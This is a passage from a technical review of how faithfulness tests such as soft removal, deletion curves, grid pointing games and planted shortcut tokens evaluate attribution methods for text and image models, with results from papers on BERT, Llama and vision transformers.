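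The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of xᵢ by the matching entry of eᵢ. The sufficiency test sets q to aᵢ, so important tokens stay mostly intact. The comprehensiveness test sets q to 1 − aᵢ, so important tokens lose the most. If a vector has 768 entries and the token's score is 0.9, about 691 entries remain in the first test and 77 in the second.

Let d(x′) be the drop in the predicted class's probability, or zero if the probability rises, and let d₀ be the drop when every vector is zero. The two metrics then simplify to

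Soft-NS = 1 − d(x′)/d₀, with q = aᵢ

Soft-NC = d(x′)/d₀, with q = 1 − aᵢ

Normalised sufficiency (NS) and normalised comprehensiveness (NC) use every token's score, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose how many top-ranked tokens to remove. Higher values are better for both.

Zhao and Aletras measured each metric's diagnosticity, which is how often it gives a real attribution method a better score than random numbers. Across four datasets and five methods, soft removal raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would give 0.5. The low values may be due partly to ties, which count against a metric, and partly to methods that were no better than random on some inputs.

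It's also doubtful that soft removal solves the original problem, because a vector with a third of its entries set to zero isn't the embedding of any word. Zhao and Aletras describe the operation as a form of dropout, which randomly zeroes entries during training to make a model more robust. BERT was trained with dropout, but at a rate of only 10%, while a soft test can zero most of a vector.

### Keeping the same amount of input

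*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) showed that soft scores also favour some methods unfairly. The attribution scores set the probability of keeping each token, so a method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text. Keeping more text usually makes the prediction more accurate, even if the method ranks the words badly.

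A version of the metrics for text generation keeps or zeroes each token's whole vector and compares the full probability distributions of the next token before and after. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and the plain gradient kept 21. Random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.087 for the plain gradient. Because random scores beat most real methods, the metric must be measuring something other than attribution quality.

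Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of tokens and sᵢ the score of token *i*. All methods then keep the same expected share of the input. The power never changes the order of the scores. Huang and Chan call the corrected metrics π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

Two made-up methods score the words in the review "This long dull film". The sparse method correctly ranks "dull" first but gives low scores overall. The dense method ranks "dull" last but gives every word a high score. The target is π = 0.5, or two of the four words.

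| Word | Sparse, original | Sparse, α = 0.5 | Dense, original | Dense, α ≈ 3.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| long | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| dull | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| film | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Expected words kept | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

With the original scores, the dense method keeps "dull" 70% of the time, almost as often as the sparse method, and keeps far more of the other words, so it could easily get the better Soft-NS score. After the correction, it keeps "dull" only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the sparse method. π-Soft-NC uses the same adjusted scores as the probabilities of *removing* each word, so it removes two words on average for both methods.

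Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and report the area under the resulting curve. With this change, random scores had the lowest π-Soft-NS of all the methods on the film reviews, both on Llama and on a second language model, Mistral. The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still had a higher π-Soft-NC than three of the eight real methods on one of the two models. On single-sentence film reviews, real methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods misorder the most important words.

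The correction doesn't make the inputs more natural. The corrected version zeroes whole vectors, so each test input has some words intact and others missing entirely, which Zhao and Aletras wanted to avoid. Only the choice of which words to remove is random. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from ordinary text. The uncorrected metrics also remain in use. *HETA* compares its new method with older ones on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and soft scores also appear in tests with distractor text.

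Huang and Chan use the corrected metrics to evaluate an attribution method of their own, Grad-ELLM. For each generated token, it takes the output of an attention block and computes the gradient of the token's logit with respect to each entry *c* of that output, written w_c. The score of input token *i* in that layer is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ_c w_c · vᵢ_c)

where vᵢ is the token's value vector. The weight λᵢ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It replaces the softmax weight, which is close to zero for most tokens. Grad-ELLM therefore gives moderate scores to many words, and it kept 62 words in the uncorrected test.

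Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, but its lead over the next best method was 0.919 to 0.887 on one and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. It did worse than most of the gradient methods on π-Soft-NS. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried several values for the number of layers to combine and kept the one that did best on these same metrics. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so a lead of 0.003 is weak evidence that Grad-ELLM is better.

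In ordinary insertion tests on Llama, Grad-ELLM did worse than every other method except ReAGent and random scores. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can swap the order of words with similar scores.

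## Do the tests agree on which method is best?

Tests often disagree, as they do on Grad-ELLM, and unnatural inputs don't explain every disagreement. Some tests measure different things, so a method can deserve a good score on one and a bad score on another.

### Single removal against cumulative removal

You et al. point out that in a purely linear network, LRP and leave-one-out both assign input i the score xᵢwᵢ, its value times its weight. The multiplications and softmax in a transformer break this equality, so one can compare how closely two versions of LRP match leave-one-out. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, while AttnLRP also sends relevance through them.

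You et al. compared them on two BERT classifiers, one for the short film-review sentences of SST and one for the long reviews of IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and computed the Pearson correlation between these changes and each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively and computed the gap between the LeRF and MoRF areas. Higher is better in every column.

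| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, LeRF − MoRF | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, LeRF − MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has the slightly larger gap. On IMDB, the correlations are almost equal and CP-LRP has the larger gap. Surprisingly, leave-one-out, the reference for the correlations, does less than half as well as either LRP method on the gap test, with a gap of 3.14.

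You et al. also replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in only some layers of BERT. If the two tests measured the same quality, a change that improved one score would usually improve the other.

| Layers with CP-LRP's rule | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–8 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 6.33 |
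| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Changing layers 1–8 raised the correlation and reduced the gap on both datasets. On IMDB, changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation and increased the gap. The table also shows that the gap is unstable on SST. Once the other eleven layers had been changed, changing the rule in the first layer as well moved the gap from 0.98 to 0.79, so the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP means little.

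You et al. conclude from the correlations that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error, and they suggest two causes. If all the raw attention scores are equal, the softmax still outputs equal positive weights, and LRP spreads relevance over tokens that may contribute nothing. If the raw scores are large but similar, the rule relies on the local slope, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely. Both arguments are plausible, but the correlations are evidence of error only if leave-one-out is the right reference, and leave-one-out's gap on IMDB is a reason to doubt that it is for long texts.

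### How redundancy separates the tests

Leave-one-out can do badly in a cumulative test because long reviews contain redundant words. Suppose a model gives the text "long dull tedious film" a logit of 4.2 for "negative". Either "dull" or "tedious" alone contributes 3, but together they contribute only 3.2. "Long" adds 1 and "film" adds nothing.

Removing either "dull" or "tedious" alone lowers the logit by just 0.2, because the other word is still there, so leave-one-out ranks "long" first. Removing both lowers it by 3.2. A method that splits this joint effect equally gives each synonym 1.6 and ranks both above "long".

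| | Leave-one-out | Split credit |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "dull" | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Score for "tedious" | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Score for "long" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score for "film" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deletion area, MoRF (lower is better) | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| Deletion area, LeRF (higher is better) | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| LeRF − MoRF | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The split-credit method easily wins the cumulative test, although its scores hardly correlate with leave-one-out. Both sets of scores are correct. Leave-one-out scores predict what happens if a single word is removed, so they suit someone who wants to know whether one edit would change the decision. Split-credit scores are better for finding all the words that support the decision, which is what the cumulative test measures.

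A long review may contain a dozen complaints, any few of which would be enough for a negative prediction. Each complaint then has a leave-one-out score near zero, so small fluctuations decide the ranking. This fits leave-one-out's weak result on IMDB. You et al. similarly suggest that correlated words in longer texts explain why CP-LRP's advantage in correlation almost disappeared on that dataset.

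The tests may disagree on IMDB partly because You and colleagues, to save computation, removed blocks of 16 consecutive tokens in the cumulative test but single tokens in the leave-one-out test. Masking may also create out-of-distribution inputs. The study covers BERT, one set of LRP rules and a small linear attention network, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on current language models.

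### Implementation invariance

You et al. also object to AttnLRP on grounds that don't depend on any removal test. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance. AttnLRP violates it because its scores depend on the order in which a network carries out its multiplications.

The earlier example of x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 shows this. AttnLRP's scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃), because the two inputs inside the brackets share half the relevance.

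Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each give the same scores for both networks. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 8 to each input. For x₁, the gradient at a fraction α of the way along the path is 12α², which averages 4 over the path, and multiplying by the input value of 2 gives 8. Both methods depend only on the function a network computes, so the placement of the brackets can't affect them.

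The same choice of brackets exists in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. The products (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) give the same output, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them to classify handwritten digits, with about 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while the correlation was 1 for integrated gradients and for leave-one-out.

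Ordinary attention applies the softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. therefore suggest only that some operations in standard transformers may have a similar problem.

Implementation invariance also doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. A method that gave every input the same score would be implementation invariant without explaining anything. On the digit networks, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two versions. On BERT, the correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero on both datasets.

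The negative correlation may be partly due to how it was calculated. You et al. divided each heatmap by its sum before computing correlations. If a heatmap's scores sum to a negative number, this division flips the sign of every score, and therefore the sign of the correlation.

### Removing the top or the bottom of the ranking first

The two halves of the LeRF − MoRF gap can rank methods differently. On SST, AttnLRP had the best MoRF area (0.05), followed by CP-LRP (0.22) and leave-one-out (0.33). The same three methods led on LeRF in reverse order, with leave-one-out first (1.11), then CP-LRP (1.00) and AttnLRP (0.88).

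The conflict can be much larger for images. Zhang and McMillan compared eleven existing attribution methods on two convolutional networks and two datasets in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). In all four combinations, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the eleven and the worst insertion score. On ImageNet with the network VGG16, its deletion area was 0.039 and its insertion area was 0.098, compared with 0.102 and 0.453 for Grad-CAM.

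Insertion roughly corresponds to LeRF, so the deletion area can be subtracted from the insertion area. The difference is only 0.06 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.35 for Grad-CAM, so the excellent deletion score of integrated gradients is weak evidence that the method works well. Integrated gradients highlights scattered pixels rather than regions. Blacking them out probably ruins a photo quickly whatever they show, and a few of them on a black background don't form a recognisable object.

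*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) reaches the opposite expectation about scattered heatmaps.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) uses a photo of a ship under a blue sky to argue that a concentrated heatmap does better in MoRF order, because removing its top-ranked pixels takes out a whole part of the image, such as the ship's outline. A scattered heatmap does better in LeRF order, because removing its lowest-ranked pixels leaves some of every part. This reasoning may hold for a retrained model, which can learn to fill small gaps, but the results for integrated gradients suggest that a model that hasn't been retrained often can't.

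For tests with retraining, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, blame the conflict on label information in the shape of the removed region. They divide the information that an altered image x′ contains about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask that marks the removed pixels:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

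The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is what the mask would still reveal about the class to someone who had already seen the altered image. If the experimenter fills the gaps with a reserved colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape is counted.

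A retrained model can then infer the label from the gap, as in the earlier example of the blanked-out ship. High accuracy lowers a method's rank in MoRF order but raises it in LeRF order, so the same leak makes the two rankings differ more.

Rong and colleagues used ROAD's noisy filling and got consistent rankings of integrated gradients and two smoothed variants in both orders. They also found that they could then skip retraining, which cut computation by up to 99%. Agreement between the orders is a good sign, but it shows only that this source of conflict is gone, and both orders could still share another bias.

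*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses such conflicts with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that evaluates methods across multiple settings. Combining settings makes sense if they are noisy measurements of one quality. It makes less sense for single and cumulative removal, which measure different qualities, because the combined rank would measure neither.

### Do rankings carry over to other models?

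Even a single test can rank methods differently on different models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) examined this in a benchmark that applied 13 attribution methods to eight image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs that restrict attention to windows, mix it with convolutions or replace the softmax. All the models classified the same 1,000 ImageNet photos, and every heatmap went through the same processing.

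One of their two faithfulness metrics, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and correlates the scores of the removed pixels with the change in the output. Some of the results are below; higher is better. RISE here is the attribution method, not the removal score.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | MaxViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.307 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | −0.328 |
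| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.013 | −0.093 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | −0.056 |
| Occlusion | 0.160 | 0.079 | 0.153 |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.065 |

Grad-CAM does best on ResNet-50, RISE on ViT-B/16, and the absolute gradient on MaxViT-S, a transformer that combines attention within blocks of the image with attention across a sparse grid. Several methods also change sign between models. A negative value means that pixels with higher scores tended to matter less.

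Some of the negative values may arise because Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before computing the metrics. A pixel that strongly opposed the prediction therefore counted as important, although removing it would raise the output. This can't explain Grad-CAM's change of sign, because the scores it produces are never negative.

The other faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Correlation, removes 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image. Its average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085, while the standard deviation across images was more than 0.2. A statistical test gave no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57). This is unsurprising because 224 pixels are less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, and removing so few rarely changes the output much. Nishankar and colleagues used the standard number of pixels and accept that other settings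 might show differences between the methods.

They also measured stability by changing each image slightly and recording how much the heatmap changed, so lower scores mean more stable heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.86 on one transformer and 73.5 on another.

Their explanation for Grad-CAM++ is that it weights each location by a fraction of the form

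D₂ / (2D₂ + S · D₃)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the logit with respect to an activation, and S is the sum of the activations in that feature map. When every token attends to every other, the terms below the line can nearly cancel, and the weight becomes enormous. In a rerun on 100 images with ViT-B/16, the median instability was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the largest value 523. A few extreme images thus account for most of the average.

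Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 in the main results but 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code. A reader comparing scores from two papers could easily mistake such a measurement problem for a real difference.

The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls within a box around the object. Its rankings of attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.35 between models, which is clearly above chance but too low to choose a method for a transformer based on results from ResNet-50. The Pointing Game measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so this correlation is not direct evidence of how well faithfulness rankings transfer between models. The benchmark also used a single random seed, and its models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some differences that seem to come from architecture. It includes AttnLRP and attention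 rollout only on ViT-B/16.

### Did the token help or hurt?

A heatmap can mark the right token as important but mislead the viewer about its effect. Suppose a model classifies "good service but horrible food" as negative, and the heatmap colours "good" most strongly. The word does affect the prediction, but as evidence against the negative label.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this error directly. They take the token with the largest absolute score s, remove it and see whether the model's confidence moves in the direction that the score implies. The explanation fails if

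s · [f(x) − f(x without the token)] < 0

A positive score fails if removing the token makes the model more confident. They tested nine attribution methods on eight models and averaged the results over three ways of removing tokens: deleting them, masking them from attention, and replacing them with mask tokens.

Liu and colleagues report that attention weights failed in about 40% of cases on two models that answer questions about images. In one case, a model correctly said that a girl in a photo was eating a donut. When the researchers removed the 10% of image regions with the most attention, the model's confidence in "donut" rose by 0.12.

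Attention nevertheless did well on sufficiency and on a deletion-type score for the same two models. It sometimes did better than attention multiplied by its gradient, even though that method failed far less often. Liu and colleagues compared explanations with different failure rates and found that the common metrics gave them almost the same scores. Those metrics average over many tokens, so an error at the top of the ranking barely changes the score. One of them is a rank correlation that uses absolute values, so it can't detect a wrong sign.

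Part of attention's failure rate arises because attention weights are never negative, so they fail whenever the top token opposes the prediction. A user who reads them only as a measure of importance, not direction, wouldn't call that an error. Liu and colleagues therefore tested which part of the gradient makes the difference. The table shows the share of explanations that failed.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
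|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Multiplying by the absolute gradient prevents many of the failures, even though it adds no sign. It must do this by ranking a different token first, one that more often supports the prediction. So the gradient helps both to choose the token and to determine whether it supports or opposes the prediction.

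Only two of the eight models were transformers, and the test examines a single token per input. It also has the weaknesses of removal, since an unnatural input can raise or lower the model's confidence. But it needs just one extra run of the model, and it detects an error that may not show up in a deletion curve.

### The right output by another route

All of these tests measure only the model's output. Zhang and McMillan argue that a method can raise the output for the wrong reason. When the experimenter restores part of an image, the model may reach the original answer through internal features that played no role in its original prediction. They call this pathway rerouting.

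To show that it can happen, they built heatmaps to score high on the insertion test. Their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image and make the logit for the predicted class as high as possible. It then averages the masks to produce the heatmap. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, EQO reached an insertion area of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. But its heatmaps were fragmented patches, and its deletion score was worse than that of any existing method.

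They then identified the internal channels that the original prediction depended on. For each image, they switched off channels in the last feature block one by one, always choosing the one that reduced the probability most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and computed

ρ = insertion area with the channels off / normal insertion area

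If a heatmap's score depends on the same features as the original prediction, ρ should be low. For the eight existing methods in the main comparison, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46 on two convolutional networks. For EQO, it was 0.79 on one and 0.82 on the other, so EQO kept most of its score without the channels that had supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score nearly unchanged.

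In a simpler check, Zhang and McMillan ran the search on a completely black image with a particular class as the target. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the masks made the model predict that class 99.5% of the time. The image contained no evidence, so the masks must have created patterns that the model responded to.

They also propose a remedy, ClipGrad, which blocks any step of the search that would move an internal activation further from its value for the original image. On DeiT-Small, ClipGrad reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1%. The insertion area fell from 0.844 to 0.609, still slightly above the best existing method's 0.596.

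The evidence for rerouting is weaker on transformers than on convolutional networks. DeiT-Small has no comparable channels, so Zhang and McMillan instead masked the patches that supported the original prediction. In this version of the test, EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.467. Either AttnLRP also reroutes the computation to some extent, or masking patches doesn't detect rerouting well. The black-image result and the larger changes in EQO's internal activations favour the second explanation.

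Rerouting seems to be a modest problem for ordinary attribution methods, at least on convolutional networks. It matters more for methods that optimise their heatmaps for the test itself, as several recent ones do. Even then, a high ρ doesn't prove an error, because a model may have redundant features just as a review has redundant words. Zhang and McMillan accept that their measures can be used to rank methods but not to certify them, since every removal changes the model's internal state.

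### Do better scores help people?

A method could pass all of these tests and still be of little use to the person looking at the heatmap. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on vision models, reports that attribution methods did little to help real users understand models in realistic tasks. The heatmaps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones.

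The problem with the film-review model that relies on ratings is easy to see once the heatmap highlights "3/10" in a few reviews. The shark is harder because a faithful heatmap may show that the prediction depends on the fin, but not whether the model responds to its shape, its texture or its contrast with the water. Fel suggests that the disappointing results may arise because heatmaps show *where* a model looks but not *what* it perceives there. The other possible reason is that the models reason too differently from people.

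Removal tests don't involve users, so a method can get a better deletion score even if its heatmaps leave out information that users need. Measuring usefulness requires an experiment with people, for example one in which they predict the model's answers to new inputs with and without the heatmaps.

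## Can attributions be checked against a known answer?

In removal tests, researchers infer which inputs matter from how the output changes without them. They can instead set up a case where they already know which inputs matter, then check whether the attributions highlight those inputs. This leaves the input intact, so mask tokens or blurred patches can't distort the result. However, it can be hard to be sure that the known answer is right. A region can't have mattered if the network has no connection between it and the output, but when the only guide is a person's outline of the object, the model may have used something else.

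### Disconnecting parts of the image

In the grid pointing game, the experimenter joins photos of different classes into one image, usually a 2 × 2 grid, and computes the attribution for one photo's class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that photo:

L = (positive attribution on the target photo) / (positive attribution on the whole grid)

A perfect score is 1, and a uniform heatmap scores 0.25.

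In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four vision transformers with 500 grids. Their method, also called DAVE, averages attributions over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. On DeiT-III, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.54 for AttnLRP and 0.30 for gradient × input, which did little better than a uniform heatmap.

These scores would measure faithfulness if the model used only the target photo. But every photo in the grid can affect the output, as in the earlier example of two similar dog breeds, so attribution outside the target may be correct. In a standard vision transformer, attention can carry information between the photos from the first layer on.

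*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this uncertainty by changing the network. In its DiFull test, each of the four photos passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes the logits. The logit for the top-left photo can't depend on any pixel in the other three, so any attribution to those pixels is an error. Removing pixels doesn't guarantee that they have no effect, because a blacked-out patch may still affect the output through its shape and position.

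In DiFull, the test described earlier, Grad-CAM highlighted both photos of the same class. It fails because it averages the gradient over all locations to get one weight per feature map, then applies that weight everywhere. Suppose a feature map responds to butterflies, with an activation of 8 in the top-left and bottom-right photos and 0 in the other two. The gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so the weight is 0.25. Grad-CAM gives each butterfly 0.25 × 8 = 2, for a score of 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each location by its own gradient, gives the top-left butterfly 8 and the other 0, for a score of 1.

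Gradient × input and integrated gradients were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. But in the ordinary grid game, their positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the target photo as inside it. DiFull detects only attributions to disconnected pixels, so a method that scattered random scores over the top-left photo would pass.

LRP also did well on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues point out that this depends on how the network is built. LRP isn't implementation invariant, so someone could construct a network with the same outputs in which LRP assigns relevance to the disconnected photos.

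DiPart is a less artificial version of the test. The photos share the convolutional layers but have separate heads, so a little information can cross the borders between photos. The results were similar to those on DiFull.

Some of the differences between methods came from the layer at which Rao and colleagues applied them. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining all of it. When they applied integrated gradients and gradient × input to the last convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid game. Blurring the input-level heatmap of integrated gradients also raised its score above Grad-CAM's on one network, VGG19. The blur adds no information about the model, so noise that cancels out over larger areas probably caused the poor score without it.

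DiFull and DiPart results so far cover only convolutional networks. A version for vision transformers would have to block attention between the photos in every layer and give each photo its own classification token.

### Planting a shortcut

A researcher can also control what the network learns instead of changing the network itself. Models often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions image classifiers that recognised aeroplanes by the image border and horses by a watermark. It also cites studies in which BERT models trained on IMDB behaved like the film-review model that relies on ratings. They largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

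Developers rarely know such shortcuts in advance, so Bastings and colleagues planted their own. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real examples, and set the labels by one of three rules:

- Single token: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 are both present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

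The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the second and third rules, some ordinary examples also received one of the special tokens but kept their labels, so that a single token wouldn't be enough to predict the label.

A planted shortcut provides a known answer only if the model uses it. If a model ignored #0 and relied on "dull", a heatmap that highlighted "dull" would be correct, but the test would count it as wrong. Bastings and colleagues therefore ran two checks on a test set in which every example contained the shortcut. A model trained with the shortcut should get almost everything right, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. The second check shows that the other words don't predict the label. Their BERT models averaged 99.9% when trained with the shortcut and scored 50% when trained on the original data.

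The first check is weaker for the token-in-context rule. Every example in this test set contains the context token, so a model that ignored the token would also score 100%. The model can learn to use the token only from the counterexamples in the training data.

If the shortcut has k tokens, an attribution method's score is its precision, the share of its k top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table shows this precision on IMDB reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

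| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. On the LSTM, it typically found only about half of a two-token shortcut. All four methods found the single-token shortcut on the LSTM every time, so testing only that shortcut would have shown no difference between them.

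The settings mattered as much as the method. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm reduced precision for BERT on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to 0.41. With integrated gradients, precision was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens but 0.28 with padding tokens. Bastings and colleagues think that such settings explain why Pezeshkpour and others found single-token shortcuts in only 12–13% of cases.

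Precision also doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is. A method that always ranks one token of a two-token shortcut first and the other near the bottom still has a precision of 0.5. Bastings and colleagues therefore also measured how far down the ranking one has to go to find the whole shortcut. For the ordered-pair shortcut in an LSTM that detects toxic comments, the norm and the mean of the gradient had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60. But one had to go through an average of 13 tokens to find both with the norm, and 21 with the mean.

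*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also modifies datasets to create known answers. It reports several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales (extracts that a model selects as the basis for its prediction), and recommends testing every new method this way before deployment.

### Using a rule of grammar

Grammar sometimes determines which word a prediction should depend on, so researchers can check an attribution without retraining the model. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. A model that correctly predicts "are" should depend on "keys".

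Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from Wikipedia sentences, with about 28,500 for each model. Every sentence has one to four nouns like "cabinet" between the subject and the verb, all of the opposite grammatical number to the subject. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get every sentence wrong. They computed attributions for the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, using only sentences where the model chose the correct form.

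They compared gradient methods with three methods that divide up the logit: CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the final vector into the updates added by each block, then traces the attention blocks' share back to the input tokens, but not the feed-forward blocks' share. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights fixed. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

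| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
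| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama and tied with or beat the gradient norm on BERT. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit did best, followed by CP-LRP. The benchmark therefore doesn't settle whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is better. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking changes, since the models have mostly similar components.

The scores aren't comparable between BERT and the other models. BERT's inputs averaged 30 tokens, compared with 11 for GPT-2 and Llama, so a random ranking finds the subject less often in BERT's inputs. They were probably longer mainly because they included the text after the verb, though Arras and colleagues suggest the cause is differences in how the models split words into tokens.

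The choice of measure can make a bad method look good. Arras and colleagues use one measure based on the assumption that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. Gradient × input came first on this measure for every model, and most other methods scored worse than random. They conclude that the assumption is wrong.

Errors in the known answer can be just as damaging. An earlier version of the benchmark, by Ferrando and others, took the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. In that study, ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60, where a sentence scores 1 if a subject token ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. Arras and colleagues used an automatic parser to find the correct subjects and got 0.81, though the parser also makes some mistakes.

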